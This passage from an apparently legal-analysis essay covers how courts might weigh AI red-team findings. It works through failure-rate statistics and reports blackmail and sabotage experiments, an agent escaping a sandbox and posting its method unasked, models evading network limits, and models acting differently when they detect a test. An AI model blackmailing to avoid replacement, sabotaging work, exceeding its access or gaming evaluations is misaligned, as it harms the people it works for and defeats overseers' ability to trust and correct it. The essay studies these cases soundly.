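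The nonprofits also face a problem that Bonta does not, because their opening examples involve agents from OpenAI and Anthropic but they are suing three other companies as well. The British court in *Evergreen* let a jury hear about failings at other sites because the same company ran them. An escape at OpenAI may show that this kind of accident can happen and that Google should have known about the danger, but not that Google's own sandbox was weak. To prove that, the nonprofits need evidence from inside Google, and so far they cite mostly press reports. Such reports can lead to better evidence but are usually inadmissible as proof that the events happened.

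They may also have to prove that they have already lost money or property because of the companies' practices they are challenging. The Unfair Competition Law has required this of private plaintiffs since 2004. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its existing mission. The Attorney General does not have to meet it, so he can sue over a dangerous practice before anyone has lost money or property.

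Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that models get around their controls credible but considers the claims about threats to human existence speculative. That seems a fair assessment of the incidents. They are a good reason to order a developer to strengthen its sandbox, or to stop running hacking tests until it has. An order to halt all advanced development at five companies would need evidence that no lesser safeguard would be enough. Escapes from weak sandboxes don't provide that evidence, because they don't show what a strong sandbox would have contained.

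## Red-team findings as evidence of risk

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. In most safety tests, the testers cause the failure themselves. A red team is a group of people, often helped by other AI models, who try to make a system misbehave. A red-team finding is a failure they produce, sometimes after switching off safeguards or inventing a situation that leaves the model few harmless choices.

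A red-team finding shows that a failure is possible under conditions the testers chose. Unlike a near miss, it does not show that the failure nearly happened in normal use. Ordinary use broke the crane's pin. If an engineer instead saws through the pin to test the safety cable and the jib falls, the engineer learns that the cable is too weak, but not how often pins snap.

Engineers in other industries are used to this limitation. A crash test shows how well a car protects people in one kind of crash, but not how often such crashes happen. When engineers test a pressure vessel beyond its working pressure, a vessel that bursts at five times that pressure is probably safe in service, whereas one that bursts at 5% above it is not. A court considering a red-team finding similarly needs to know how far the test was from normal use.

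A deliberate test can still supply part of a risk calculation. The NRC's analysts multiply the probabilities that successive barriers will fail, and testing is often the best way to measure one of those probabilities. If an engineer sawed through the pins of 100 cranes and the cable gave way on ten, the test would give a good estimate of how often the cable fails once the pins have failed, but not of how often the pins fail.

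### From a finding to a risk

A prosecutor who wants to turn a red-team finding into an estimate of risk needs to know four things:

- how often the model meets a realistic situation like the one in the test;
- how often it fails when testers repeat the test, since a model can respond differently each time;
- how often the safeguards in the real product would stop the failure;
- how often a failure that gets past them would hurt someone, and by what steps.

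Multiplying the four gives a rough risk per use. Like the calculation for the crane's cable and alarm, this one is less reliable when safeguards can fail together. A request that misleads a model may also mislead a monitor built from the same model.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers run a scenario 300 times and the model never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit, but is less accurate for very small tests.

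| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, 300 test runs would have only a 3% chance of catching even one failure, but a million comparable uses would produce about 100. Comparable uses are those that could trigger the same failure, so requests for recipes do not count when estimating how often a model will explain how to make a bomb.

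*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to compare models, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores may differ about tenfold in expected failures. The total also depends on whether testers count only harmful answers, every answer in which the model did not refuse, or even gibberish. A developer's lawyer will want to count only harmful answers, while a prosecutor will prefer the widest definition.

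Testers who try each harmful request only once can badly underestimate what a model might do. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, including one for help writing an email to trick people into revealing their banking details. Llama-3.1-8B, a freely available model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took one answer to each. When they took 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

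A lawyer could accurately quote either figure. The 74% figure is relevant when an attacker can keep asking, or when a service has so many users that somebody will get the rare answer, but it would mislead a jury about what happens when one person asks once. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one wording is weak evidence about another.

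### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can't practically run every test a billion times, so researchers have tried to forecast rare failures from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a bad answer, even if that probability was tiny. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts to much larger numbers of prompts.

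Suppose the riskiest of 10 prompts typically produces the bad answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest of 100 once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 1,000 prompts would then produce the bad answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 10,000 about once in 60.

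Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. In their wider tests of forecasts for the riskiest prompt, 72% came that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it reassures the developer. The method also relies on real users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but an attacker will change tactics after each refusal.

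Forecasts like these can help a developer decide where to look for problems. They are less useful to a judge weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk, since a precaution that is worthwhile at one failure in 1,000 may not be at one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues developed a way to measure the risk from a single question that requires fewer answers. They altered a model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original would give those answers a thousandth as often, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of that size from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a commercial product rarely have.

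In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to make tests more realistic. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

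They also tested how well prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, like those a red team collects, predicted changes after release. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose by at least half or fell by at least a third, those prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulated conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time. The comparison covers only a few categories of content, but it suggests that hard tests are poor evidence of whether ordinary use is becoming more dangerous.

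Simulation has limits too. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, though they did better for behaviours that had changed substantially. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method for such rare events and tests it on how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources. A prosecutor will still depend largely on red teams for evidence of the rarest and worst failures.

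### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic published the best-known red-team findings of this kind in June 2025. Its researchers studied what they called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent deliberately acts against the organisation it works for. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the researchers tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces.

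In the main scenario, the model handled email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%.

Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that the researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model. A 96% rate in 100 runs means the true rate for that scenario is probably between 90% and 98%. The result is clearly repeatable, but it is no evidence of how often the scenario would occur in practice.

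A second scenario trapped the executive in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and let the model cancel the alert to the emergency services. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time when the scenario gave it no reason to let the executive die, so simple confusion probably does not explain the high rates.

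Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute were sceptical of this kind of work. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They argued that the blackmail scenario pushed models towards blackmail and closed off other ways to reach their goals, so it revealed relatively little about how common such behaviour would be in the real world.

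Red-team findings can become exaggerated as people repeat them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker about being blind. Later accounts often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had used the site on the model's behalf. A court would need the full record of what the testers said and did.

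Anthropic acknowledged in its own report that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and it called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived". The prompts also placed the important facts next to each other, which may have encouraged the models to use all of them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use.

Variations on the experiments answer some of the criticism. Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, replied to critics that a model still resorted to blackmail when the researchers removed any conflict between its goals and the company's. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes another scenario, with no threat to replace the model, in which a competitor asked it for confidential plans after the company's goals had changed. The misbehaviour therefore did not depend on one carefully arranged scenario, although all the scenarios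 were fictional.

Anthropic's later explanation gives the critics some support. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and had not prepared them to act as agents. Given the scenario, a model tended to continue it as a dramatic story about an AI. An executive who receives a real threat may not care whether the model was continuing a story, but it matters for estimating how often such threats would occur, since most office email does not resemble a dramatic story.

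Suppose companies give email agents a billion tasks a year. One task in ten million presents an agent with both a threat and a damaging secret, and human checks stop nine out of ten blackmail messages. If agents resort to blackmail 96% of the time in that situation, about ten messages a year would get past the checks. At 79%, about eight would. If the situation arose only once in ten billion tasks, even the 96% rate would lead to only about one message a century getting through. The experiments measured the blackmail rate well, but nobody has measured how often the situation arises, which affects the number of messages far more.

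Evidence from real use can begin to fill that gap. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a public software project, to pressure him into reversing the decision. This case makes the blackmail scenario less far-fetched, but estimating how often agents respond this way would require knowing the number of similar rejections.

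In the new experiments by Lynch and colleagues, models worked on a fictional research project they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did in one, and ten other models never did. Since each model had only 20 runs, the true sabotage rate for any of those ten could still be as high as 14%. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail, so they warn against using the figures to rank models.

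### The model that went further than asked

In 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Its system card, a safety report that developers publish with a new model, describes a test of an early version. A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model found a way onto the wider internet and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

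The model escaped because a tester told it to, so the escape proves an ability but not a tendency to escape unprompted. The posting is evidence of how the model behaves when it exceeds its instructions, and it could have helped an attacker who found the details. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* records both as one incident. Counting entries would therefore give an escape that a tester requested the same weight as an attack that nobody requested.

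The result was also more limited than the word "escape" suggests. The model controlled a computer separate from the one it was running on, and did not reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems. In another test, run by outside evaluators, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

Anthropic reports less dramatic findings that are better evidence of risk, because they include how often the behavior occurred and the model had not been ordered to escape. During training, the model sometimes got around network restrictions without being asked, to download data that would help it finish a task. It tried in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. However, the figures come from training, not customers' use, and Anthropic says the model used the access only to complete its tasks.

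Anthropic tested the model for dangerous behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The testing missed the worst problems, which appeared later when Anthropic monitored its employees' use. Long sessions on real networks were hard to imitate, and the worst behaviour was too rare to appear in a small sample. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and changed the training in response. A developer that relied only on its red team would have missed this evidence.

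### Models that recognise a test

A test is misleading if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had a model sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many tests were recognizable by their format, such as an exam question or an instruction to put the answer in a particular file.

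A model may recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined had different internal representations for test prompts and real ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which the effect of evaluation awareness on safety behaviour varied in size and direction between models. In one study it cites, adding or removing a model's statements about being tested had little or no effect on its answers.

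A model that recognizes a test can look safer than it is. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was a test. Recognizing a test could also make a model look more dangerous, if the model responds to an obvious fiction by playing the villain. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test more often than the other models tested, and it also committed secret sabotage most often. But it committed secret sabotage in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced that suspicion and four of the eight in which it did not, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion made sabotage more likely.

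Training can also make a test result misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios similar to a test lowered its misbehaviour score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did. A carmaker could similarly strengthen only the corner of the car that hits the barrier in a crash test. A developer that cites a perfect score in its defence should therefore have to explain how the model achieved it.

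Some evaluators have refused to rely on results they considered unrealistic. Willison quotes Anthropic explaining that it did not publish full results on the blackmail scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess another model's alignment for a similar reason. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic judged this rate low enough to trust its overall assessment, but there is no agreed threshold a court could compare it with.

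### Whether testing makes a developer more liable

A developer that tests thoroughly creates a dated record of what it knew. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions of Mythos Preview were when it first let its staff use them. Not knowing could be a reasonable defence for the first few weeks, but Anthropic could not use that defence for a similar model after publishing the system card. Other developers would also find it harder to plead ignorance, since they could read the card three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

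A developer that avoids testing for fear of creating evidence against itself gains less protection than its lawyers might expect. Under the British approach in *Exolum*, its ignorance would not disprove the risk, and it would struggle to show that running a few thousand inexpensive tests was not reasonably practicable. In an American workplace case, the government can rely on what the industry recognised, so proof that the hazard was recognised may come from the developer's competitors.

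Courts could also discourage testing by misreading the results. Suppose one developer runs 30,000 realistic tests and finds three serious failures, while another runs 300 and finds none. The first can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 3,900, but the second only that its rate is below about one in 100. A judge who compared the number of failures would penalise the developer with the better evidence of safety.

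A developer should still answer for what it does with a finding. If the first developer released the model without addressing the three failures, a prosecutor could fairly use the test records to show that the developer had ignored a warning. If the developer fixed the causes and retested with new scenarios, the same records would help its defence. Legal privilege would not normally cover records of routine tests.

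### Protection for outside testers

Independent researchers can look for failures that a developer would rather not find, but they take legal risks. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice usually breaks its terms of service and may look like an attacker to the company. The company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith research in the public interest if the researchers followed established rules for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. When the paper was written, Meta and Anthropic reserved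 that decision for themselves.

The commitments would also make enforcement easier. Under most disclosure rules, the researcher tells the company about a flaw before telling the public, so the company has a dated warning from someone it does not control.

A safe harbour would not give outside researchers everything they need to measure risk. They would still be testing the public product, without the developer's logs or unreleased models. Williams and colleagues did find, however, that a public collection of old chats could give rough forecasts of misbehaviour. A safe harbour also would not oblige the company to fix the problems researchers found.

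The promise would bind only the company that made it. If a researcher's test agent broke into someone else's server, the owner could still sue and a prosecutor could bring charges. Only legislators could protect the researcher from lawsuits and prosecution, and they would have good reason to exclude tests that put other people's systems at risk.
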